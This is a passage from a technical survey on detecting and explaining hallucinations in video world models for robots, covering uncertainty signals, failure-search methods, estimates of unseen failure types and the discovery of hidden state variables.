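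Training on a broader category can cover more cases. The Wisconsin team did not have to name every way two vehicles can collide, because its accident videos contained many different collisions. But the labels used to give extra weight to road users in those videos covered only people, cars, trucks, buses, trains, motorcycles and bicycles, so a deer or a mattress on the road would have received no extra weight.

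## Do the model's own signals show when it is inventing?

Nobody can list every rare object in advance, so developers would benefit from a warning that doesn't depend on such a list. Ideally, a number calculated while the model runs would rise whenever a prediction became unreliable, before anyone knew the true outcome. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) propose three such numbers and argue that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue". If they are right, developers could use these numbers to find gaps in a model's training data and fill them with new recordings.

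To test this, they built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 recordings (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated tasks that include robot manipulation, walking, mazes and arcade games. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks and set aside the other ten for later. The model follows the design of Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3. An encoder compresses each frame into a latent state, a dynamics model predicts the next latent state from recent latent states and the action, and a decoder turns the prediction into an image.

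### Three stages at which a prediction can go wrong

The model may misrepresent the scene before it predicts anything. In one example, the model encodes and decodes an unfamiliar maze, and the reconstruction has the player and the goal in the right places but the walls of a maze from the training data. The model then previews any plan in the wrong maze.

The dynamics model may also ignore the action, so the video looks plausible but hardly depends on what the robot does. Hansen and Wang test for this by randomly swapping actions between recordings. If the swap raises the error of the next-step prediction by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored.

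Finally, the rollout may continue in an impossible way. In Pong, for instance, the ball may teleport back into play when a player scores. Hansen and Wang count a rollout as diverged if it is no closer to the real video than the last real frame repeated to the end.

### Three signals and a correction for motion

The round-trip residual tests whether a predicted latent state ẑ survives being turned into a picture and back:

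u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖.

A corrupted latent state tends to change during the round trip, which gives a large residual. The test would miss a substitution if the encoder gave an unfamiliar maze exactly the latent state of a familiar one, because that state would survive the round trip. In practice the substitutions were not that exact, since the average residual (after a correction for motion) was 3.9 on ten new tasks and 1.3 on ten familiar ones.

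The dynamics model starts from random noise and reaches its prediction in several steps, estimating the finished result at each one. Flow instability measures how far this estimate moves, on average, between steps in the second half of the process. If the estimates of a ball's position are 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.0, the average move is about 0.07. If they are 3, 1, 4 and 2, it is about 2.3.

Inter-seed variance measures how much a single trained model's prediction changes when it starts from different random noise, given the same past and the same action. If the model predicts the ball at position 3 for all four seeds, the variance is 0. If it predicts positions 1, 3, 1 and 3, the variance is 1.

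All three signals also rise when a lot is moving, even if the prediction is good. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each signal by m, the typical change in the latent state from one frame to the next. A signal of 2 becomes 0.5 in a busy scene with m = 4 and stays at 2 in a quieter scene with m = 1.

### How well the signals track error

Hansen and Wang tested the signals on 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames from the 200 training tasks. They measured, in decibels, how much closer each rollout was to the real video than a prediction that just repeated the last frame. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with this gain, so higher signals usually went with worse rollouts.

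They also report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Predictor | Ignored actions | Diverged rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Flow instability | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Motion alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.81 | 0.73 |
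| Number of training frames for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Motion alone predicts divergence about as well as the three signals do, probably because a repeated frame is hard to beat when almost nothing moves. Low motion therefore reduces the measured gain, and it also raises any signal that has been divided by motion, so even a useless signal can seem to work. Suppose a signal equals 1 in every task, and the model's typical error is 0.2 in two tasks whose typical motion is 0.1 and 1. Divided by motion, the signal is 10 in the first task and 1 in the second, while the gains are about −6 dB and +14 dB. The signal seems to identify the bad rollout, although it contains no information about the model. Some of the −0.80 correlation may arise this way. The scores for ignored actions are better evidence, because there the signals clearly beat motion.

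The AUROC figures also seem to measure how well the signals distinguish between tasks, rather than between moments within a task. The number of training frames is the same for every sequence from a task, so as a signal it would score exactly 0.5 within one task. A robot needs a signal that identifies which second of a rollout is unreliable, and these figures don't show how well the signals do that. The error measure averages over the whole picture, so a small glass vanishing from a rollout would hardly affect it.

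### Filling gaps with 50 recordings

Hansen and Wang then used the round-trip residual to choose new data. The model predicted the results of many possible action sequences, and the simulator ran the one with the highest residual. They collected 50 trajectories this way for each of the ten new tasks and ten familiar ones, and trained the model further on the resulting data.

Without adaptation, a planner using the model scored 0.28 out of 1 on the new tasks, compared with 0.12 for random actions. Adaptation raised the score to 0.33 with trajectories chosen using the residual, and to 0.36 with trajectories from either human players or expert controllers. Adapting on trajectories of random actions lowered the score from 0.28 to 0.23, so 50 trajectories help only if they show useful behaviour. The smaller differences are uncertain because the planner had three trials per task.

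The encoder and decoder caused much of the trouble on new tasks. Their reconstructions scored 38 dB on familiar tasks and 17 dB on new ones, so the squared error was more than a hundred times larger on the new tasks. An existing encoder and decoder, trained on far more varied video, scored about 36.5 dB on both without adaptation. This strongly supports the coverage explanation of redrawn mazes.

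Rebalancing the original data also helped. The 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the training frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. When Hansen and Wang continued training with every task sampled equally often, rollouts improved by an average of 0.88 dB and all three signals fell. But the table shows that the number of frames for a task barely predicted whether the model would fail on it. Frame count is a crude measure of coverage, since a thousand frames may be nearly identical, but the result suggests that some tasks are also harder to predict.

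### A trained confidence estimate for each region

A signal for the whole frame doesn't show which part of the picture is wrong. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents C3, a small network that takes a video model's internal features as input. For each small piece of the compressed video, C3 estimates the probability q that the piece is accurate, meaning that its error is below a threshold. During training, the team compared generated videos with real ones and set y to 1 for each accurate piece and 0 for each inaccurate one. One version of C3 is trained to minimise the Brier score, the average of (q − y)². If 70% of similar pieces are accurate, the average penalty is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is lowest at q = 0.7, so training favours probabilities that match how often the pieces are actually accurate.

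In one video, a robot picked up a carrot that had appeared from nowhere, and C3 marked the area as uncertain. Over a whole test set, the relationship between confidence and error was weaker. On Bridge, a dataset of robot recordings, the correlation was −0.37 for a version with a fixed threshold and −0.17 for a version with an adjustable one. On the more varied DROID dataset, it was −0.15 for the adjustable version. These figures are hard to compare with the 0.80 from MMBench2, because high correlations are easier to achieve across its 200 very different tasks.

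The probabilities were nevertheless fairly accurate on average, with a typical calibration error of 0.07 on DROID. A detector can have a low calibration error without being much use. If 90% of all pieces are accurate, a detector that always outputs "90%" has no calibration error, but it cannot pick out the invented carrot.

Mei and colleagues also generated several videos from the same input and used the spread between them as a signal. The spread had a correlation of 0.42 with error, compared with −0.36 for C3 in the same test (the signs differ because C3 measures confidence). C3's main advantage is therefore that it needs only one video.

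C3's theoretical guarantee covers only data like the training data. The team tested C3 on 50 robot trajectories with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, objects or gripper coverings, and the calibration error rose only to 0.10. But all these changes were visible to the camera, and the team chose gripper coverings light enough not to alter how the robot moved. The test doesn't show what C3 would do with a familiar-looking cup that was unusually heavy.

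### Could the predicted state occur at all?

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) checks a world model's predictions without needing labelled examples of errors. It adds noise to real latent states and trains a separate network to point from each noisy state back towards states that can follow the current one. The network then turns each of the world model's predictions into a vector whose length grows with the prediction's distance from these reachable states. A long vector is a sign that the prediction may be wrong, and its components show which patches of the image are suspect.

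The team tested MEND on DINO-WM, an existing world model that predicts image features, in two simple navigation environments. They counted the half of the predictions with the largest errors as hallucinations. MEND reached an AUROC of 0.80 in one environment and 0.69 in the other, while a simple statistical baseline scored 0.65 and 0.63. Even in the first environment, MEND rated a hallucination as less suspect than a good prediction about 20% of the time.

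Moving the predictions along the arrows reduced their error by only 6.4% and 3.0%. Alrasheed and colleagues explain that part of the error comes from predictions that are wrong but reachable. If an agent should move right and the model shows it moving left, the result is still possible, so no arrow points away from it. They also tried a detector that checks whether the predicted change fits the action, but it scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

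A rollout can also start in an unfamiliar state and drift into a familiar one. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied this in Dreamer models on four simulated tasks. They trained five additional networks to predict the next latent state and used their disagreement as a warning. When a 50-step rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its ordinary level, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The rollouts seemed to move towards states that were common in the training data, where the next step is easy to predict. Berger and colleagues saw this pattern by visually inspecting the latent space, and they treat it as a tentative observation.

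The models also overestimated the rewards. Driving models were similarly optimistic when they predicted safe endings for real crashes. If disagreement falls during a rollout, a planner could still use the highest disagreement from the whole rollout as a warning. That would not help with rollouts that began in familiar states, because their error grew while disagreement stayed low throughout.

### When every seed agrees on the wrong answer

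Suppose a model learns from recordings of a steel ball rolling across a table past a hidden electromagnet. The magnet is off in every recording, so the model learns that the ball rolls straight. One day the magnet is on, and the ball swerves two units to the side.

Every noise seed and every separately trained model predicts the same straight path, so the predictions have zero variance. The predicted frames look like thousands of real ones, so they survive the round trip and the estimates settle quickly. C3 has learned that such predictions are almost always accurate, and MEND has learned that a straight path follows. Every signal is low even though the prediction is wrong by two units. Recording another million balls with the magnet off would only lower the signals further.

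A gap in coverage could explain the model's failure when no recording shows the magnet switched on, but it can't explain every such failure. Suppose the magnet was on in half the recordings. The data now densely cover both settings, but the footage still doesn't show which one applies. A model that has learned the correct probabilities shows the ball going straight half the time and swerving half the time, so half its videos are wrong. More recordings would make the 50% estimate more precise without revealing the setting. Hansen and Wang did not test such a case, and they leave open whether their findings carry over to real robots with partial observability.

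Haklidir (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, describes a similar problem in a driving simulator and calls it "observability blindness". Five networks with different random starting weights learned to predict the next observation, and their disagreement determined how closely a learning driver followed a teacher that had data on every vehicle. In the hardest setting, the simulator hid each vehicle half the time by replacing its measurements with zeros. The networks soon agreed, so the extra guidance lasted for only about 2,800 of 50,000 training steps. Haklidir attributes this agreement to the zeros, which a network can predict without any information about the hidden vehicle.

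The fall in disagreement is weak evidence for this diagnosis, because the guidance ended even sooner when the simulator hid only 10% or 25% of the vehicles. The argument about the zeros is more convincing. Haklidir suggests training the networks to predict the full state, including the hidden vehicles, but has not tested this. That change may not be enough, because with enough data, networks trained on squared error would all learn the same average position for a hidden vehicle and agree again. They would also need to predict how widely its position might vary.

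### Chance, thin data and missing variables

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into an aleatoric part, due to chance, and an epistemic part, due to lack of knowledge. For several separately trained models, a common estimate is

total variance = average variance within each model + variance between the models' averages.

The first term on the right is meant to measure chance, and the second lack of knowledge. The magnet example shows how this can go wrong. Let 0 stand for the straight path and 2 for the swerve.

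- **Thin data.** There are only a few recordings of a new kind of ball, and three models confidently predict 0, 1 and 2. The variance within each model is 0 and the variance between them is 2/3, which correctly indicates a lack of knowledge.
- **A hidden magnet that was on half the time.** With enough recordings, every model predicts 0 or 2 with equal probability. The variance within each model is 1 and the variance between them is 0, so the missing variable looks like chance.
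- **A hidden magnet that was always off.** Every model predicts 0 with certainty. Both terms are 0, although the squared error is 4 when the magnet is on.

Training more models doesn't solve this. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) points out that the members of an ensemble normally belong to the same class of model, so their disagreement doesn't reflect errors that come from the class itself. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that shared errors can occur even when no variable is missing. They trained an ensemble of small networks on a curve with rapid wiggles and almost no noise. The networks all smoothed over the wiggles and made similar predictions, and their estimates of the noise in the data included the resulting error.

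Variance between noise seeds measures something different from disagreement within an ensemble. Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* that the spread between samples mixes chance with lack of knowledge. A perfect model of a coin toss would have a high inter-seed variance. Hansen and Wang describe this variance as epistemic uncertainty, and *EpicWorldModel* (2026) likewise treats samples from one model as an ensemble. FLARE, the method Gupta, Meyer and colleagues propose, holds the random noise fixed and estimates how much the output would change if the network had other weights that also fit the data. This is closer to a measure of how sparse the training data is, although they tested it on artificial time series, not on video world models. FLARE would not find the magnet either, because other weights cannot supply a variable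 that the inputs don't contain.

The way each signal works suggests what it can register:

| Signal | Chance, or a hidden variable that varied in training | Thin data |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | No, if each outcome looks familiar | Often |
| Flow instability | Possibly | Often |
| Inter-seed variance | Yes, unless one outcome is very rare | Often |
| Disagreement between trained models | No, given enough data | Yes, until a rollout drifts into familiar states |
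| C3 | Yes, where errors were common in training | Sometimes |
| MEND | No, if each outcome is reachable | Only if the prediction leaves the reachable states |

None of the model's own signals can reveal a hidden variable that never changed in training. Rare changes are nearly as hard to detect, because a few seeds will usually all show the common outcome.

No signal in the table distinguishes chance from variation in a hidden variable, because the difference depends on what the sensors record. According to *JUCAL* (2026), more examples reduce epistemic uncertainty, while measuring more features of each example reduces aleatoric uncertainty. Adding a feature can increase epistemic uncertainty at first, because the model has more to learn from the same number of examples.

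A developer can use this difference as a rough test. If different noise seeds give different predictions for a situation, the developer can add many more recordings of it and retrain the model. If the spread of predictions shrinks, the data were probably too thin. If it stays the same and separately trained models produce a spread of similar size, more recordings of the same kind are unlikely to help, but a new sensor might.

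## Can anyone produce a complete list of what a model omits?

A developer who has added sensors, trained probes and run paired tests has a list of only the omissions those methods found. To complete it, they could search for more failures, estimate how many kinds of failure remain unseen, or try to work out which variables the system contains and compare them with those in the model.

### Searching for failures

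*Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents BasinLens, a program that searches for starting conditions under which a world model predicts badly. The paper tests it mainly on LeWM in PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a block to a goal.

BasinLens describes each starting condition by the horizontal and vertical positions of the robot, the block and the goal. Each of these six coordinates has five allowed values, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Removing those in which the robot or the goal is too close to the block leaves 12,016 candidates. The simulator accepts all of them as ordinary starting conditions, so altered images cannot explain a failure.

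To test a candidate, the researchers run the simulator and the model with eight random seeds and average the four largest prediction errors. The search can afford 64 such tests, about 0.5% of the candidates. It starts with three random ones. After each test, a statistical model estimates the score μ(x) of every untested candidate x and the uncertainty σ(x) of that estimate. BasinLens then collects two sets of proposals:

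- **Global proposals** are the candidates with the highest μ(x) + 0.35σ(x), wherever they are. A candidate with an estimate of 1.3 and an uncertainty of 0.5 gets 1.475, so it ranks above one with an estimate of 1.4 and an uncertainty of 0.1, which gets 1.435.
- **Local proposals** come from the four worst failures found so far, by changing one coordinate at a time.

The program tests the best candidate from the two sets, giving candidates small bonuses for being close to a known failure and for being unlike anything already tested. Shi and colleagues compared it with random search and with Bayesian optimisation, which uses only the global proposals. Each method had 64 runs, and a run counted as a hit if it found a score of at least 1.60.

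| Method | Runs with a hit | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 10.9% | 1.512 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 40.6% | 1.547 |
| BasinLens | 54.7% | 1.572 |

The best scores differ by only 4%, so the large differences in hit rate depend partly on where the threshold is set. BasinLens found 35 hits and Bayesian optimisation found 26. That gap could be due to chance, although BasinLens also did better on best scores.

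A run also counts as a hit if it finds just one candidate above the threshold, even if it misses all the others, so a hit does not provide a complete list. If random search gets a hit in 10.9% of runs of 64 tests, then roughly 20 of the 12,016 candidates score above the threshold. Shi and colleagues accordingly describe the output as a record of what the search found and do not claim that it covers every high-risk region.

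Keeping the most extreme of 64 noisy scores will select some candidates that scored badly by chance along with the real failures, so the researchers retested their finds in two smaller sets of candidates. With new random seeds, 24 selected conditions had an average error of 1.311, only slightly higher than the 1.186 for the simulator's default start. The more convincing test moved one coordinate to the next allowed value. The neighbourhoods of the eight worst failures had an average error of 1.252, compared with 0.608 around middling candidates and 0.546 around random ones. The failures therefore belong to wider regions where the model is unreliable.

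Simpler methods sometimes matched or beat BasinLens. When only one factor varied, Bayesian optimisation found one of the worst 2% of candidates in 87.5% of runs, compared with 86.7% for BasinLens. On a small grid of 431 combinations, random search scored 82.8% and the standard version of BasinLens scored 80.3%, although two variants of BasinLens reached 96%. In four studies of Atari world models, random search or Bayesian optimisation performed best. Single-coordinate edits seem to help most when the coordinates mean different things and interact.

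The search varies only the coordinates the tester has specified. If LeWM ignored the weight of the block, none of the 12,016 candidates could reveal it, because none changes the weight. The search also needs a simulator to supply the true outcome. It finds a set of positions where the model goes wrong, but a person still has to work out what the model lacks.

### When the planner does the searching

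A planner that uses a world model to choose actions also inadvertently searches for the model's errors. Suppose the model wrongly predicts success for one plan in 1,000. If a planner tries ten random plans, there is about a 1% chance that they include one of these. If it tries 9,000, they will almost certainly include at least one, and the planner will choose that plan if its predicted result is better than that of any plan that would work.

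*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this effect. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats the process 30 times. The researchers ran the current plan in a simulator after every round. In a task called Wall, where an agent must go through a door into another room, the success rate with the DINO-WM world model rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The model's predicted cost fell throughout, so the plans appeared to be improving even after their success rate began to drop.

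In seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plans failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that plans from an earlier round had solved. In the other six, they failed on at most 8%. Limiting actions to the range of the training data lowered this failure rate from 52% to 37% on the Wall task but made no difference on a cube task, where most of the bad plans combined ordinary actions in a sequence that the model mispredicted. Scores calculated from the model's own predictions hardly distinguished the failing plans from the good ones (AUROC of at most 0.63).

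*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) attributes such failures to gaps in training coverage. Planners choose actions only for their predicted results, so they push the model into latent states that were rare or absent in training. The paper proposes running the planner's action sequences, recording the actual outcomes and training the model further on them.

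Tian and colleagues repaired the planner without changing the model. They trained a small network that takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the actions between them. The planner then penalizes plans whose actions don't match this estimate. This raised the success rate on Wall from 39% to 76%.

They also traced the failures on Wall to position labels in the training data that disagreed with the pictures. Training the model further on corrected labels gave a success rate of 82%. The planner's failures had exposed an error that nobody had been looking for. But planning exposes only errors that make a bad plan look good. If the model wrongly predicts that a good plan will break a glass, the planner discards the plan and the error goes unnoticed.

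Better training is unlikely to remove all such errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies, or rules for choosing actions, in the wrong order. For example, the model might predict 8.0 for policy A and 8.5 for policy B when A actually earns 10 and B earns 9. The paper proves that, in systems with finitely many states and actions, if policies may change over time, every imperfect model misranks at least one pair unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or every policy has the same value. The proof doesn't establish how serious the mistake is or whether a planner would come across it. Under a looser definition of exploitability, the paper derives a planning horizon within which exploitation cannot occur.

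### Sorting failures into types

Searches and planners can produce thousands of failures, many with the same cause. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) sorts robot failures into types automatically. A vision-language model generates a likely cause for each failure from frames before and after it. A language model then groups these explanations several times, using differently worded instructions, and merges the results into one set of types. Finally, it assigns each failure to a type and flags any that don't fit, which may be new types of failure.

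The team tested this on 100 simulated kitchen failures that experts had already explained and sorted into eight types. The automatic explanation agreed with the experts' in 76% of these cases, and in 57% of 30 recordings of a real robot. Many failures therefore had a doubtful explanation before the sorting began. The resulting types were sensible but broad, such as failures of manipulation and control.

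These were failures of robot controllers, but the same steps could be applied to failed rollouts. The explanations come from video and information about the task, so they are likely to omit any cause that the camera cannot show. If a ball swerves because of a hidden magnet, the vision-language model will probably give some visible reason, and the failure will end up under the wrong heading.

### Estimating what remains unseen

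Once failures have types, a developer can estimate how likely the next failure is to be of a new type. Suppose testing has produced 60 failures, and nine of the types have each appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is

chance of a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ failures seen = 9/60 = 15%.

To see why, pick one of the 60 failures at random and pretend it has not happened yet. Its type would be new if none of the other 59 failures shared it, which is true of 9 of the 60. If the 60 failures came from 1,000 tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new type of failure is about 9/1,000, or 0.9%.

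The 15% is the estimated probability that a failure belongs to an unseen type, not a count of those types. There could be 150 unseen types that each account for 0.1% of failures, or just one that accounts for 15%. The second case would be surprising, because a type that common would probably have appeared among the 60 failures. The estimate also doesn't measure how harmful the unseen types are.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought this method to software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate the chance that the next insect they catch belongs to a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains how it can be useful even when testing finds no errors. A tester can sort all of a program's behaviour, including harmless behaviour, into types. An error would be a new type, so the chance of a new type is an upper limit on the chance of an error. If 10,000 tests reveal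 no errors and five types of behaviour appear only once, the chance that the next test reveals an error is at most about 0.05%.

#### Why a clever search spoils the estimate

The estimate assumes that each test is an independent draw from the same distribution. BasinLens breaks this assumption by design, because it tests similar conditions after it finds a failure. Suppose these follow-up tests find each of the nine rare types once more. There are now 69 failures and no types seen only once, so the estimate falls from 15% to zero. But the nine extra tests stayed close to known failures, so they provided no information about the unseen types.

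Böhme tested six pieces of software for a total of 8.2 months, using a program that adapts its search to earlier results, and found that the bias of the estimates fell as the number of tests grew. Testing a world model takes far more resources. Google's software-testing service was running about ten trillion tests a day at the time, whereas BasinLens was limited to 64 tests.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, correct for the bias by giving each newly discovered type a weight,

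weight = P(x)/Q(x),

where P(x) is the probability of test condition x in ordinary use and Q(x) is the probability with which the tester chose it. Suppose a robot meets wet floors 10% of the time and the tester chooses them half the time. A new type of failure on a wet floor then counts as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 of a discovery, and one on a dry floor counts as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

The tester must know both probabilities, and Q(x) must not be close to zero for any condition that occurs in use. BasinLens always tests the highest-ranked candidate, so nearly every other candidate has no chance of being tested next. A developer could fix this by drawing some tests at random from ordinary use. If one test in five were drawn this way, for example, no weight could exceed 5. The developer would still need to know how often each condition occurs in ordinary use, which is hard to know for a robot that will work in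 people's homes.

#### Deciding when to stop

Developers also tend to check the estimate repeatedly and stop when it looks good, which favours lucky moments. Li and colleagues handle this with an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance of a new type of failure is below some value u. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money. Each test multiplies the money by

1 + λ(u − new),

where "new" is 1 if the test reveals a new type of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. With u = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, a test without a discovery multiplies the money by 1.05, and a discovery multiplies it by 0.55. If the true chance is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the game is fair. As long as the chance is 10% or more, the gambler has at most a 5% probability of ever turning 1 unit into 20. A developer who sees the money reach 20 can therefore stop with 95% confidence,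 however often they have looked. This takes 62 tests in a row without a discovery. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, so that the many discoveries made early in testing don't ruin the gambler.

In practice, stopping can take much longer. Li and colleagues applied the method to records of AI coding agents that contained 538 types of failure. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a session revealing a new type was below 10%. Few developers could run 3,045 physical trials with a robot, and many would want a limit far below 10%.

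The result also depends on what counts as a new type. A vanishing cup and a vanishing box may be two types that have each appeared once, or one type, "object vanishes", that has appeared twice. The method allows either choice, but the second gives a lower estimate for the same model. The method also counts only detected failures, so it misses damage that no sensor records.

### Counting the variables in a video

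Failures reveal omissions only indirectly. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried the more direct approach of counting a system's variables from video. They trained a network to predict the next two frames from the previous two, using a latent state with far more numbers than the system needs, then measured how many independent directions the latent states varied along.

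The measurement relies on how the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. Over small distances, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line, multiplies it by 4 if they lie on a surface, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ if they fill d dimensions. If the number grows 16-fold, the latent states fill four dimensions.

The method correctly gave four variables for a pendulum with a second pendulum hanging from it (two angles and their rates of change) and six for an elastic version. But the team rounded each estimate to the nearest even number, reasoning that positions and velocities come in pairs, so a system with five variables would come out as four or six. The nine systems also included flames and a lava lamp, for which nobody knows the right answer.

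Knowing how many variables describe a system doesn't identify them. Chen and colleagues point out that a pendulum's state can be described by its angle and angular velocity, or by other sets such as its kinetic and potential energy. They trained a second network to compress the latent state to the number of variables they had counted. Like the features of a sparse autoencoder, these variables were unlabeled. The team then trained another network on examples with known angles, and could recover a single pendulum's angle from the variables to within about 6° on average.

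The count also excludes anything the camera cannot show. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024), which builds on this work, makes explicit the assumption that every state produces a unique observation. Two balls that look alike but differ in temperature violate this assumption. A quantity that stays constant throughout the recordings adds nothing to the count either, because it doesn't spread the latent states in any direction. For example, a count based on videos of one pendulum leaves out the pendulum's length, even though length affects every swing.

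Counting the dimensions that a world model's latent states fill could still expose some omissions when the number of variables in the true state is known. The state of PokeWorld, the simulator in which a finger pushes objects, has eleven numbers. If all eleven varied independently and the latent states filled only eight dimensions, the model would have to be missing something. If they filled eleven, the model could still be missing something, since some of the dimensions might encode the background.

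### From a count to equations

Schmidt and colleagues go further with a version of world2vec in which readable equations determine how the latent state changes. Each equation is a sum of simple terms, such as z₁ or z₁z₂, and training pushes the coefficients of unnecessary terms towards zero. They tested it on 71 chaotic systems, after scrambling each system's variables into 50 observed numbers.

The results depended on how much the systems varied. A linear map from the latent state recovered the true variables with a median R-squared of about 0.7 when the systems followed their equations exactly, and about 0.97 when the researchers added strong random disturbances. The disturbances push the state in every direction, including ones it would otherwise seldom take.

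The paper shows the recovered equations for one system, chosen from the ten with the most consistent rollouts. Schmidt and colleagues had to align the latent variables with the true ones to write these equations in physical terms. This can't be done for an unfamiliar system, because nobody knows its true variables.

Training several models and looking for disagreements can miss omissions, because the models may all leave out much the same things. This happened with world2vec. The version that kept only 39% of CartPole's true state had latent states that matched across separately trained copies with an R-squared of 97%.

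#### Naming the hidden states

Large language models can propose variables in words and equations. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested nine of them on 80 simulated systems, including one in which two populations compete only through two hidden food supplies. Working as an agent, each model chose experiments within a limited budget and wrote a program listing the system's states, which of them were hidden, and how they changed. The programs then had to predict the results of new experiments, including some with unfamiliar conditions, deliberate disturbances or much longer durations.

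The best agent, GPT 6 Astra, solved 48 of the 80 systems, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven agents solved between 17 and 24. Lack of data was often not the problem. In 55% of the failures, the true program passed the tests once its unknown coefficients were fitted to the experiments the agent had run.

On 18 systems with hidden states, programs with the right number of hidden states succeeded about as often as the others, in 8 of 69 cases compared with 11 of 93, or about 12% for both. This comparison is imperfect because the number may have been easier to find in some systems than in others. In a cleaner test, four agents investigated the same 18 systems again with every hidden state recorded. Successes rose from 8 to 17 out of 72 attempts, so more than three quarters still failed. Even with all the variables, the agents often wrote the wrong equations.

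Behaviour does not determine even the number of variables. Of the 230 programs that passed the tests, 25 had a different number of hidden states from the true program. Agents also included channels they should have left out. Some systems had measurement channels that carried only noise or a copy of another signal, and 115 of 127 final programs for those systems tried to predict at least one such channel.

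The agents had two advantages in finding a complete list that they would not have in a kitchen. Every true system could be written in the language they used, and in many systems an agent could use some of its resources to find out whether another hidden state existed.

### Complete for which questions?

A list of omissions, like Vakalis's task closure, can be complete only for stated questions, a stated horizon and a stated range of situations. Chen and colleagues' count, for example, is complete for a pendulum of fixed length. In UNSATZ, a program with the wrong number of hidden states can still pass every test.

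*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds this into the design of a world model. The agent faces a series of tasks, and its latent state can grow with each new one. The paper defines the necessary variables for each task as those that directly affect the reward, plus those that directly affect these variables at the next step.

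This definition has a short horizon. Suppose the reward depends on a block's position, the position depends on its velocity a moment earlier, and the velocity depends on its mass. The definition then includes the position and velocity but not the mass. That may be enough to predict the next step if the velocity is known, but not to predict the result of several pushes.

A list can also be adequate in one range of situations and useless in another. In the UNSATZ system with two populations, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash replaced a term that kept one population stable. The new program's error was 76% lower on the agent's own experiments, but on the hidden tests it rose from 0.29 to 126, because the new equation makes the population grow without limit above a certain size. At the lowest feeding rate, the agent's experiments had never reached that size.

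A complete list of omissions is sometimes possible within stated limits. Vafa and colleagues could check a model's knowledge of Manhattan against every legal turn on their map. The map doesn't include roadworks or flooded streets, so a model could match it perfectly and still send a driver into them.

Writing variables down explicitly doesn't prevent omissions either. The programs in UNSATZ name every state and every equation, but 490 of the agents' 720 attempts failed. BasinLens also has an explicit list, the six coordinates that its search varies. In PushT, that list omits the block's starting angle, even though the block can turn and Shi and colleagues use a probe to read its angle from LeWM's latent state.
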